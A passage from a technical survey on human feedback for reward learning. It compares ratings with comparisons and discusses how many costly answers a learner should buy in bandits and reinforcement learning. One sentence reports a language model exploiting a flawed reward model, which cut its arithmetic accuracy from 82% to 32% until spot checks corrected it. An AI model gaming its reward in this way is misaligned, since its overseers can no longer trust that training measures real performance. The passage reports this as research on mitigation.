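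Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how much data the researchers discard. Wang and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons and rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those were far apart. Dropping the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores. The raw figure is the better one for planning a purchase of comparisons, because the discarded answers cost as much as the rest. The near-ties are also the pairs for which a comparison should give a learner the most information about the gap.

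### Models trained on scores and on choices

Wang and colleagues used these data to train reward models, all starting from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two replies the higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores for helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Scores for five qualities | 92.4 |
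| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

With about 3,000 test items, differences of half a point mean little. Scores and weighted choices did equally well, and plain choices did slightly worse. The annotators' direct choices also contained information that their scores lacked. In early trials, Wang and colleagues computed choices from the score differences, and these made comparatively poor training data for a Bradley–Terry model.

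Bansal and colleagues trained their reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5, because human ones were too expensive to collect in bulk. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings (0.6 cents each) and $600 for 46,500 comparisons (1.3 cents each). A comparison cost twice as much because GPT-3.5 judged each pair of replies in both orders, to cancel any preference for the reply that came first. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies by a small language model, Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model.

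When people judged by comparing, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with one trained on ratings and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When people judged by scoring, the gains were about 5 points with the ratings model and 4 with the comparisons model. Which reward model looked better therefore depended on how people judged the answers. It is also hard to attribute the comparisons model's larger gain to the type of feedback alone, because that model had learned from almost twice as many answers at four times the price.

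In robotics, the evidence leans towards ratings, but most of it comes from simulated people. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed showing a person one clip of a robot at a time and asking for a rating such as "bad" or "good". They first tested this with a program that computed the answers from the task's true reward. For a walking robot, ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, and more classes made the results worse. In their study with real people, participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. This contrasts with the quick comparisons on Mechanical Turk, possibly because a person can take in two circles at a glance but has to watch two clips and remember both.

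Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, developed R4, a method that uses only the order of the rating classes. They tested it against an earlier method that learns from ratings and three methods that learn from comparisons, on six simulated robot tasks. With the same number of answers, R4 learned faster than all four other methods in three tasks and reached a higher final reward in four tasks.

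The answers again came from the true reward, this time through a rater that made no mistakes. Without mistakes, a rating with several classes has an obvious advantage over a yes-or-no choice, but in practice human errors decide which works better, and the test left them out. In another respect the test favored comparisons, because a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give as many comparisons as ratings.

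Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks. They chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. R4 learned almost as well from their ratings as from simulated ones. The participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which shows that rating is manageable. It doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing, because nobody in this study gave comparisons.

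### Rankings and groups

A single question can also cover more than two items, so each one collects more judgements. Two recent studies timed people answering questions of this kind.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, asked people on Prolific, a recruitment website for studies, about the emotional tone of words. In one format, the participant picked the most positive word in a list and labelled it positive or negative. In another, the participant ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 83 participants for picking and 63 for ranking, with 20 questions each per format. For a list of $k$ words, the average times in seconds were close to

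$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63k, \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = 4.41k - 0.32$$

Picking from four words took about 6.5 seconds, and ranking them took 17.3. For labelling a single word, which amounts to a rating on a two-point scale, the researchers assumed 4.4 seconds. They then simulated annotators from published word scores and counted the questions that a learner needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying those counts by the times gives the total effort:

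| Question | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label the pick | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the positive ones | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labelling, but it took only about 40% less time and was slightly slower than picking. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimate that picking gives the most information per second with lists of three words, while ranking keeps improving up to ten, the longest list they considered. These results depend on how fast people can use the interface, so they may not apply to long replies or video clips.

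Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people compare groups of clips. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. Each spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 21 minutes with the group tool, in varying order. When a participant preferred one group to another, the software turned that answer into as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group.

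The group tool produced 86.7% more pairs than ordinary comparisons in the same time, with an error rate of 10.8% compared with 12.8%. But the pairs from one answer aren't independent, so the gain in information was probably smaller than the gain in pairs. The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with ordinary comparisons, but with ten participants this difference isn't statistically significant. Participants found the group tool more useful but harder to use.

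Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69% improvement in final reward, but only in simulation. The simulated user chose which groups to compare by looking at their true average rewards, which a real user can't see. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of pairs, the remaining advantage was no longer significant.

These robot studies count a choice as an error when it conflicts with the task's reward function. That was reasonable for the hopping robot, because the instructions explained exactly what counted as better. In other tasks, a choice that conflicts with the reward function may not be a mistake. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared robot clips while seeing each clip's true reward. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.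 Counting such choices as errors would make careful raters seem less careful than they are.

### Running a pilot

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items with known values, then choosing the format with the smaller expected error. The break-even formula from Fisher information makes this practical because it requires only each format's error rate and cost.

The other studies suggest how to collect scores and comparisons. The same people should use both formats, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for differences between formats, as they could be in Bansal and colleagues' study. Each person should use the two formats on different items, because a choice between two replies isn't independent of the scores that person has just given them. The wording should stay the same in the pilot and the main collection. *Influencing Humans to Conform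 to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a learner reached near-optimal behaviour more often when the question asked about the quantity that the learner's model assumed people were comparing. Rewording the question for a different model gave no consistent benefit. The designer should also record the time taken and the number of answers, which would have settled the uncertainty about Shah and colleagues' times.

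Let $e_C$ be the error rate of the comparisons and $e_R$ the error rate of choices computed from pairs of ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of a correct comparison are β times the gap. With Gaussian noise, two ratings put the options in the right order with probability $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt{2}\sigma)$. If the pairs in both formats have similar gaps, the gap cancels out:

$$\beta\sigma \approx \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-e_C}{e_C}\right)}{\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-e_R)}$$

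For the piano notes, $e_C$ is 20% and $e_R$ is 31%, so βσ is 1.39 divided by 0.70, or about 2.0. The break-even value for ten nearly tied options is 1.34, but these notes were further apart, since people chose correctly 80% of the time. At that accuracy, a comparison gives only 64% as much information as it would at a tie, which raises the break-even value to about 1.7.

Rating a note took 13.4 seconds, and comparing two notes took 13.2 seconds if the ten notes formed five pairs. For someone who pays by the hour, the break-even value therefore stays at 1.7 and comparisons are the better choice. But Shah and colleagues paid 20 cents for either version of the task, or 2 cents per rating and 4 cents per comparison. At those prices the break-even value rises to 2.4, and ratings are the better choice. In the test with five workers per format, which compared the two at equal pay, comparisons did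 slightly better (0.444 against 0.508), but the results varied by about 0.3 from one draw to the next.

A pilot can't settle a case this close. Even with 50 people per format and five pairs each, both error rates are uncertain by about three percentage points. If the true rates were 23% and 28%, βσ would be about 1.5, and ratings would be slightly better even for someone who pays by the hour. The distance task is much clearer. Its βσ is about 11, and would still be above 4 if the scorers' true error rate were 40% instead of 46%. The break-even value for the 16 distances is about 2.6 even if a comparison costs twice as much as a rating, so comparisons are the better choice at either price.

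## When should a learner pay for a numerical reward?

A pilot can show which kind of answer gives more information for the money, but the learner still has to decide each round whether another answer is worth buying. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* gives the example of a medical trial in which two treatments are cheap, but having a doctor evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. If the trial stops, all later patients may get the slightly worse treatment, but continuing it means paying for more evaluations.

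In general, a learner should ask for a numerical reward when the expected gain from the answer over the remaining rounds exceeds the cost of asking. An answer helps only if it changes the learner's choice, so the expected gain depends on how likely that change is and how much it would improve the results.

### The worth of one rating

Suppose the learner knows the value of option B and estimates that option A is better by $m$. Its posterior for the gap is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Without further information, it will choose A in every remaining round.

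A rating of A with noise σ would shift the learner's estimate of the gap. The learner moves its estimate by a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of the difference between the rating and what it expected, and that difference has a typical size of $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Before seeing the rating, the learner can therefore predict that its new estimate will be normally distributed around $m$ with a standard deviation of

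$$t = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If the new estimate is still positive, the learner stays with A and the rating has changed nothing. If it is negative, the learner switches to B and avoids an expected loss of that size in each round. Averaging the avoided loss over all possible ratings gives

$$\text{gain per round} = t\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{t}\right) - m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{t}\right)$$

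where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve and $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve. The learner multiplies this gain by the number of rounds left and asks if the result exceeds $c$. If A looks worse than B, $m$ stands for the size of the gap. The learner then usually has to use A for a round to get it rated, which adds $m$ to the price.

With $s$ and σ both equal to 1 and ten rounds left, the formula gives these values:

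| Estimated gap $m$ | Chance that the rating changes the choice | Expected gain over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.82 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.005 |

The learner is equally uncertain about A in every row, yet a rating is worth about 400 times as much at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 2. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. (The same reasoning applies to comparisons, but a comparison shifts the estimate by a different amount.)

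### Why single ratings can look worthless

The formula gives the value of a single rating, so it can badly underestimate the value of asking for several. Suppose the email assistant has an exact value for formal replies and estimates that short ones are better by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The user's ratings have noise of 0.3 and cost 0.01 each, and 100 emails remain. One rating is then worth only 0.0007, less than a tenth of its cost, because a single noisy score will almost never make formal replies look better. But the average of ten ratings has noise of only 0.095. Ten ratings cost 0.1 and bring an expected gain of 0.25 over the other 90 emails.

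A learner that values ratings one at a time would never start asking here. *Active Reinforcement Learning* points this out and proposes a rule of thumb that values a series of ratings together. The learner estimates how many ratings the second-best option would need to catch up with the current best, and multiplies that number by the query cost. It asks while the total is less than a set multiple of the reward it expects to lose by committing to the current best. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled both high and moderate query costs better than the others.

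Posterior sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because it treats the values it draws as correct, and a learner that knew the values would have no reason to pay for a rating. Optimism, another common exploration method, assumes that uncertain options are as good as they plausibly could be, and it fails for the same reason. A learner can use either method to choose which option to try, but it needs a separate rule for when to pay.

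In a bandit, that rule only has to determine when to stop asking. A learner that doesn't ask enters the next round with the same information and less time to use it, so a rating that wasn't worth its price before is worth even less now. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that a learner loses nothing, on average, by asking first and then committing to one option. The proof takes any strategy that mixes paid and unpaid rounds and moves the paid ones to the front. For the remaining rounds, the learner repeats one choice, drawn at random from those the original strategy would have made without paying. The expected total stays the same because the average rewards don't change over time.

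The result doesn't apply to an assistant that handles different kinds of email. Even after it has learned what the user likes in replies to colleagues, it may still need ratings when the first customer complaint arrives.

### How many ratings to buy

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, worked out how the number of ratings should depend on the price. Suppose that after $n$ ratings a learner loses about $K/\sqrt{n}$ per round, where $K$ depends on the problem and the algorithm. Over $T$ rounds, the ratings and the lost reward together cost at most about

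$$cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is smallest at $n = (TK/2c)^{2/3}$. If the price rises eightfold, the learner should buy a quarter as many ratings. If the run is eight times as long, it should buy four times as many.

With this number of ratings, the total loss grows in proportion to $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. In ordinary bandits, the worst-case loss grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. The difference comes from nearly equal options. To tell two such options apart, an ordinary learner loses only the small gap between them each time it tries the worse one, while a learner that pays for ratings loses the full price $c$ for each rating, however small the gap.

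Buying a fixed number of ratings wastes money when one option is obviously better. For two options, one of known value, Tucker and colleagues therefore also derived a stopping rule that reacts to the ratings. Telling apart two options with a gap $g$ takes up to about $8\ln(2T/\delta)/g^2$ ratings, where $\delta$ is the risk of error that the designer accepts. Choosing the wrong option for the whole run costs $gT$. The two costs are equal when the gap is

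$$w = \left(\frac{8c\,\ln(2T/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

which the paper calls the "worth-it width". The learner stops asking once it is confident that one option is better, or that the gap is smaller than $w$. For rewards between 0 and 1, a price of 1, a 5% risk of error and 10,000 rounds, $w$ is about 0.22. With a million rounds it falls to 0.05, because even a small mistake then becomes expensive. Unlike the value-of-information formula, this rule needs no prior beliefs about the options. In exchange it relies on worst-case bounds, so it may keep asking longer than a well-informed learner would.

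Prices can also differ between options, since an expert can check a short factual answer much faster than a legal argument. The main algorithm of Schur and colleagues uses ratings of cheap options to estimate the value of similar expensive ones. When several options might still beat the current favourite, it tends to choose those that are cheaper to rate. It stops asking for ratings when no other option's possible advantage over the favourite, adjusted for price, exceeds a threshold that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds.

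All these learners see only the reward of the option they use. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) introduced a setting in which the learner can pay to see the reward of any option in any round. An assistant could then send a formal reply and also pay the user to rate a friendly draft, without the risk of sending it. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini extended this to choices that depend on the situation in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025). If the user's tastes are stable and one option is clearly best in each situation, the total loss, including the price of ratings, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If tastes can change arbitrarily, the learner has to keep buying ratings, and the loss again grows with $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

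Sometimes a user limits the number of questions instead of setting a price. For this case, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues proposed in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) that the learner ask whenever the confidence interval for a reward is wider than one divided by the square root of the available budget. With a budget of 100 questions, that threshold is 0.1. They also found that asking at every opportunity until the budget runs out works surprisingly well when situations arise at random. This approach can fail badly if the most important situations come after the budget is gone.

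### When choices have lasting effects

In tasks with several steps, a rating matters only if it could change the learner's plan. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* illustrates this with two small tasks. In "Late Fork", the learner always goes through the same steps until it makes a choice at the end, so it should ask for ratings only there. In "Early Fork", it chooses between two routes at the beginning, and every reward along either route affects which one is better, so it should ask about all of them.

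The same distinction applies to a travel assistant. If every itinerary starts with the same train to the airport, the assistant gains nothing by asking how much the user likes that train, even if it is very uncertain about the answer. But ratings of hotels can change the choice of flight if the first choice is between two cities.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into a formula for how often to ask about an action in a given situation:

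$$N = \frac{k \times \text{episodes left} \times \text{value of knowing the reward}}{c}$$

An episode is one complete run through the task, and $k$ is a constant that the designer sets. The algorithm estimates the value of knowing a reward by comparing the plans it would make with and without that knowledge. The plans are identical for an unavoidable step, so the value is zero. In tests on a task with many unavoidable steps, this method did better than rules that asked about everything equally often. On a simple chain of steps, it asked for too many ratings and did worse than a method that used simulation to choose one limit for all actions.

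A more thorough approach is to simulate the future, including the answers the learner might get and how it would use them. An algorithm called BAMCP does this, but it hardly ever asked for feedback in a bandit problem where the best strategy was to ask at the start. Asking is worthwhile only if the learner uses the answer well for many rounds, and the learner in BAMCP's rough simulations didn't. In an improved version, BAMCP++, the simulated learner also learns from its simulated answers.

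With two options that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the best achievable reward once it had more than 15 rounds. On 25 random tasks with five situations and three actions, it earned 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that asked about each action the first few times it came up. On the largest Early Fork task, with 50 episodes, the simple rule earned 42.9 and BAMCP++ earned 32.9, because BAMCP++ had to plan much further ahead with the same number of simulations. Simulating everything follows the general rule most faithfully, but asking a fixed number of questions per action can work better when computing power is limited.

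An agent can also need to take a separate action to see a reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees the coins' values only after pressing a button, and it loses reward while this monitoring is on. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible, takes the nearer one and never presses the button. Researchers call such problems monitored Markov decision processes. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but it should still do what the supervisor would have rewarded. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if no action ever reveals the rewards.

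The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prices audits during a task separately from checks of the final result. An audit reveals a hidden fact in time to change the next action, while a final check can only improve later attempts. Audits can also make learning much cheaper. If success depends on a combination of several hidden facts, the final result is only weak evidence of which early clues predicted them, whereas each audit isolates one fact. In Wang's simulations with four such facts, learning from final results alone cost 87 times as much as learning with audits.

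When only the final result matters, a few checks can be enough to correct a flawed automatic score. Wang fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Training on the reward model's scores alone cut accuracy from 82% to 32%. When Wang verified 5% of the responses and used the results to correct the estimates for the rest, accuracy reached 98%, as high as with full verification. Arithmetic suits this method because a check gives a definite answer, unlike a person's rating of an email.

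### Exploring first and asking later

An agent can often learn how its surroundings work without asking for any ratings, and then decide where ratings would help. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this in two phases. In the first, the agent explores without any reward and records which actions it took in which situations. In the second, it asks a teacher to label some of those actions as good or bad, which is a rating on a two-point scale.

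The agent chooses recorded actions for the teacher to label one at a time. At each step, it considers all the reward functions that are compatible with one another on the actions already chosen, and adds the action on which those functions disagree most. It repeats this until the list is full. The choices do not depend on the teacher's answers, so the teacher can label the whole list in one sitting. The agent then fits a model to the labels and plans using the model's predictions, treating an action as good if the model gives it more than a 50% chance of the label "good".

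Kong and Yang assume that the teacher's answers have a margin, meaning that the chance of the label "good" is always at least some distance from 50%. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time about every action has a margin of 0.3. The number of questions needed is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{H \times (\text{complexity of the reward})^2}{\text{margin}^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. The formula doesn't contain the complexity of the surroundings or how close to perfect the final plan has to be. This is possible because the true rewards are only ever 1 or 0. Once the model classifies every action correctly, it has no remaining error to reduce. For values on a continuous scale, greater precision would normally require more ratings.

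In a small simulation, the algorithm needed about 70 questions to find a plan whose reward was within 0.02 of the best possible, while a version that learned passively needed about 200. With a margin of 0.05, the algorithm needed about 150 questions and 2,000 steps of exploration to get within 0.01. With the same number of questions, raising the margin from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

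The saving shows that choosing questions well can matter as much as deciding how many to ask. But the algorithm selects questions on which the possible reward functions disagree, whether or not the answer would affect the decision. It might ask about the train to the airport, even though every itinerary includes that train. The algorithm also ignores the query cost, because the margin, the complexity of the reward and the accepted risk of failure determine the number of questions. If that number is too high for a designer, the algorithm gives no guidance on which questions to drop.

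### Asking when the policy is undecided

Another common approach is to ask whenever the learner is undecided about what to do. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, measured indecision by the entropy of the policy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses option $a$ in the current situation. A policy that splits its choices evenly between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and one that chooses the first option 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33.

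In each round, the learner observes the situation and calculates the probability of choosing each option. If the entropy of these probabilities is below a threshold, it acts alone and learns from the reward. If the entropy is above the threshold, it consults an expert. With action recommendation, the expert names one or more suitable options and the learner picks one of them at random. With reward manipulation, the learner makes its own choice, and the expert gives numerical feedback by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward if that choice isn't among the recommended options. Either way, the learner then updates its policy using the resulting reward.

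Seraj and colleagues give a bound on the expected regret:

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{(1-p)\,T|A|\ln T}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{pT(1-q)}{1-q+\ln T}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of rounds in which the learner asks, $q$ is the expert's accuracy and $|A|$ is the number of options. The first term covers the rounds in which the learner acts alone, and the second covers the rounds in which it asks. If the expert is always right, both terms are zero when the learner asks in every round. Minimizing the bound would then mean always asking, because the bound includes no penalty for questions.

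The second term also looks too small for recommendations. In this model, a fraction $1-q$ of the expert's answers name a random option, and the learner always follows the recommendation. The loss from those answers should grow in proportion to $pT(1-q)$, without the division by $\ln T$.

For their experiments, Seraj and colleagues used three public datasets, Bibtex, Delicious and Media Mill, in which each item has several correct labels. The learner picks a label and earns 1 if it is correct. A program that knew the correct labels played the expert. The results below are average cumulative regret for learners based on PPO, a standard method for training policies, so lower is better:

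| Dataset and use of the expert | 20% accurate | 40% accurate | 60% accurate | 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bibtex, recommendation | 122.8 | 121.2 | 120.9 | 121.8 |
| Bibtex, penalty | 121.0 | 115.8 | 121.5 | 121.5 |
| Delicious, recommendation | 111.4 | 134.2 | 175.2 | 136.8 |
| Delicious, penalty | 101.4 | 119.3 | 127.1 | 139.9 |
| Media Mill, recommendation | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
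| Media Mill, penalty | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 38.6 |

For Bibtex and Media Mill, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For Delicious, the least accurate expert gave the best results whichever way the learner used the advice. Seraj and colleagues suggest that an accurate expert leaves the learner too little opportunity to explore, while random advice makes it try more options. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the 60% expert's recommendations did much worse than the 80% expert's. In the experiments, a learner that consulted an expert in fewer than 30% of training steps could beat TAMER and EE-Net, a neural bandit algorithm, neither of which uses the entropy rule.

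Entropy captures part of what makes an answer valuable. In the worked example with $s$ = 1, posterior sampling would choose the worse-looking option 42% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 2% of the time at a gap of 2. The entropies are 0.68 and 0.11, so a learner with a sensible threshold would ask only in the first case.

But entropy doesn't measure the stakes. If every value, uncertainty and error in the example were a hundred times smaller, the entropy would still be 0.68, but a rating would be worth 0.019 instead of 1.93. Entropy is also the same whether ten rounds remain or one. And if two options are equally good, the policy's entropy may stay high forever, so the learner would keep asking about a choice that makes no difference.

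Seraj and colleagues set the threshold by hyperparameter search, trying a range of values and keeping the one that performs best. The threshold doesn't account for the price of the expert's time, so the rule doesn't make the learner ask less when that time becomes more expensive. A designer could subtract the cost of questions from the score used in the search, but would have to repeat the search whenever the price changed.

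### Asking when the estimates are too uncertain

Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, measure uncertainty in units of reward instead. Their learner keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit both the rewards it has seen and the expert's past choices. For each option, this set gives a highest and a lowest plausible reward. The learner provisionally picks the option with the largest highest plausible reward. If the gap between that option's highest and lowest plausible rewards is below a threshold Δ, the learner uses the option and sees its reward. Otherwise the expert chooses for that round.

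The expert can give three types of feedback. In the first, the expert chooses an option and the learner sees only that choice, as when a doctor takes over a treatment and the system never receives the outcome. In the second, the learner also sees the resulting reward. In the third, the expert predicts a numerical reward for every option, which gives the learner the most information but takes the most effort.

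The width rule ensures that any option the learner uses on its own is at most Δ worse than the best one, as long as the true reward function is in the learner's set. This suits tasks in which a single bad choice could cause harm. Under the rule, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$ and only slowly with the length of the run.

However, the width doesn't depend on how the favourite compares with its rivals. In the worked example, a range of two standard deviations either side of the estimate has a width of 4 whether the gap is 0.2 or 2. MixUCB would therefore query the expert in both cases or in neither, although their entropies are clearly different. It may query the expert about an option that is certainly the best, just because the estimate of that option's reward is imprecise.

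Because Δ is in units of reward, a designer can relate it to the price. Su and colleagues show that the best threshold for overall reward is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{d^2\,(\text{expert's average loss} + \text{price of a question})}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The expert's average loss comes from choosing imperfect options, so a less competent expert raises the threshold just as a higher price does. If this combined cost rises eightfold, the threshold doubles and the limit on the number of questions falls to a quarter. The cube root comes from the same balance as in the worth-it width, between paying for answers and living with small mistakes.

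This threshold guarantees performance at least as good as that of LinUCB, a standard algorithm that never asks the expert, only if the combined cost of a question is at most about $d/\sqrt{T}$. The expert has to be cheaper and better in longer runs, because LinUCB has more time to learn from free rewards.

In their experiments, Su and colleagues picked thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75 that gave ranges of a reasonable size, rather than using the formula, and set no penalty for asking questions. On artificial data with three options and a noisy expert, the learner stopped asking after about 100 rounds when it saw only the expert's choices. It stopped within 30 when it also saw rewards or got predictions for every option. When it saw only choices, or choices and rewards, it earned less in total than LinUCB, because the expert made many poor choices during the rounds it took over.

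MixUCB did better on real data about a food-handling robot, heart disease and medical images. LinUCB did poorly there because it predicts rewards with a linear formula that doesn't fit these tasks. For the two medical datasets, though, the simulated expert gave the correct diagnosis every time, so MixUCB earned the full reward whenever it handed over a case. Its totals include these rewards but subtract nothing for the expert's time.

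## When should a learner pay for a comparison?

A comparison has only two possible answers, so a learner can compute in advance how each would change its estimates. As with a rating, the learner should ask for a comparison only if the expected gain from a better choice exceeds the cost of asking.

### The worth of one comparison

Suppose again that the learner estimates A to be better than B by $m$, with a standard deviation of $s$. The rater perceives the gap with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ and picks the option that seems better. This is Thurstone's model, and it approximates a Bradley–Terry rater when $\tau$ is about $1.7/\beta$. The learner's uncertainty and the rater's noise combine into a standard deviation of $v = \sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$, so the learner's predicted probability of a vote for B is $\Phi(-m/v)$.

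A vote for A would only confirm the learner's choice. A vote for B would lower the estimated gap to

$$m_B = m - \frac{s^2}{v}\cdot\frac{\varphi(m/v)}{\Phi(-m/v)}$$

If $m_B$ is still positive, the learner will use A whatever the rater answers, and the comparison is worth nothing. If $m_B$ is negative, the learner switches to B and avoids an expected loss of that size in every round. Multiplying the avoided loss by the chance of a vote for B gives

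$$\text{gain per round} = \max\left(0,\;\frac{s^2}{v}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{v}\right) - m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{v}\right)\right)$$

The table shows the gain over ten rounds when $s$ and τ both equal 1. For contrast, the last column shows how much one rating of A with noise 1 is worth when the learner already knows the value of B.

| Estimated gap $m$ | Chance of a vote for B | Estimated gap after that vote | Gain from one comparison | Gain from one rating |
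|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.56 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 0.2 | 44% | −0.43 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 36% | −0.23 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.005 |

At small gaps, a single yes-or-no answer is worth almost as much as a number. Both come from the same noisy impression of the gap. A rating reveals the impression's size and sign, while a comparison reveals only its sign, but a learner with two options can use a rating only to decide whether to stay with A or switch to B. At $m$ = 0, it would switch whenever the rating put A below B, which a vote for B also shows. At $m$ = 0.2, it would switch only if the rating put A more than 0.2 below B, so the two kinds of answer lead to different choices only when the rater's impression falls between −0.2 and 0. This happens about 6% of the time, and the options are then so close that the wrong choice makes little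 difference.

If the rater makes no errors, one comparison settles the decision and a rating could add nothing. As the noise grows, a single comparison is useful over a narrower range of gaps. When τ equals $s$, it has some value only when $m$ is below $0.87s$, and when τ is three times $s$, the limit falls to $0.27s$. warmTSOF likewise has a rule of asking only about close options.

### When one answer can't change the choice

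The zeros in the table can mislead a learner that values its questions one at a time. A rating always has some value because an extreme score could overturn any estimate, but a comparison has no extreme answers. At $m$ = 1, a vote for B would still leave A ahead by 0.08, so a learner that looks only one question ahead would never ask for a comparison.

But a second vote for B would put B ahead by 0.33, and the chance that both votes go to B is 11%. Over ten rounds, the option of asking twice is worth 0.37, more than one rating is worth. The learner can stop if the first vote goes to A, so it would ask 1.24 questions on average, and the plan is worthwhile at any price below about 0.30 per question. At $m$ = 2, B would need three votes in a row, and the chance of that is about 1%.

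The email assistant has the same problem with comparisons as it had with ratings. It estimated that short replies were better than formal ones by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a user with β = 10, one vote for the formal reply would reduce that lead only to 0.04, so short replies would still be ahead. These calculations assume that the rater's errors are independent.

### Asking while several options could be best

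A learner can avoid undervaluing a series of comparisons by asking until the data rule out every option but one. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called AURORA that works this way. Its learner never sees a reward. In each round, it observes a situation (such as the type of email to answer), picks two options, and decides whether to ask an expert to compare them.

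AURORA keeps every preference function that fits the past comparisons reasonably well. For the current situation, it finds the best option under each function. If the same option is best under all of them, AURORA uses it without asking for a comparison. Otherwise, any of the options it found could be the best, so it draws two of them at random and requests a comparison.

At first, the learner draws all candidates with equal probability to learn as much as possible. It also keeps a running estimate of how much reward it may have lost by exploring this way. Once the estimate reaches a limit proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, the learner starts drawing candidates less often the worse they look.

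Sekhari and colleagues prove limits on both the regret and the number of questions. Without logarithmic factors and a factor for the difficulty of fitting the preference function, the limits are

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\left\{\sqrt{AT},\; \frac{A^2 d}{\Delta}\right\}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim \min\left\{T,\; \frac{A^3 d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

Here $A$ is the number of options, $T$ is the number of rounds and Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other in any situation. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how many separate observations a learner needs before it can predict the rest, and for linear functions it is roughly the number of features. The learner doesn't need Δ as an input. In the worst case its regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, as it would if the learner saw a reward in every round.

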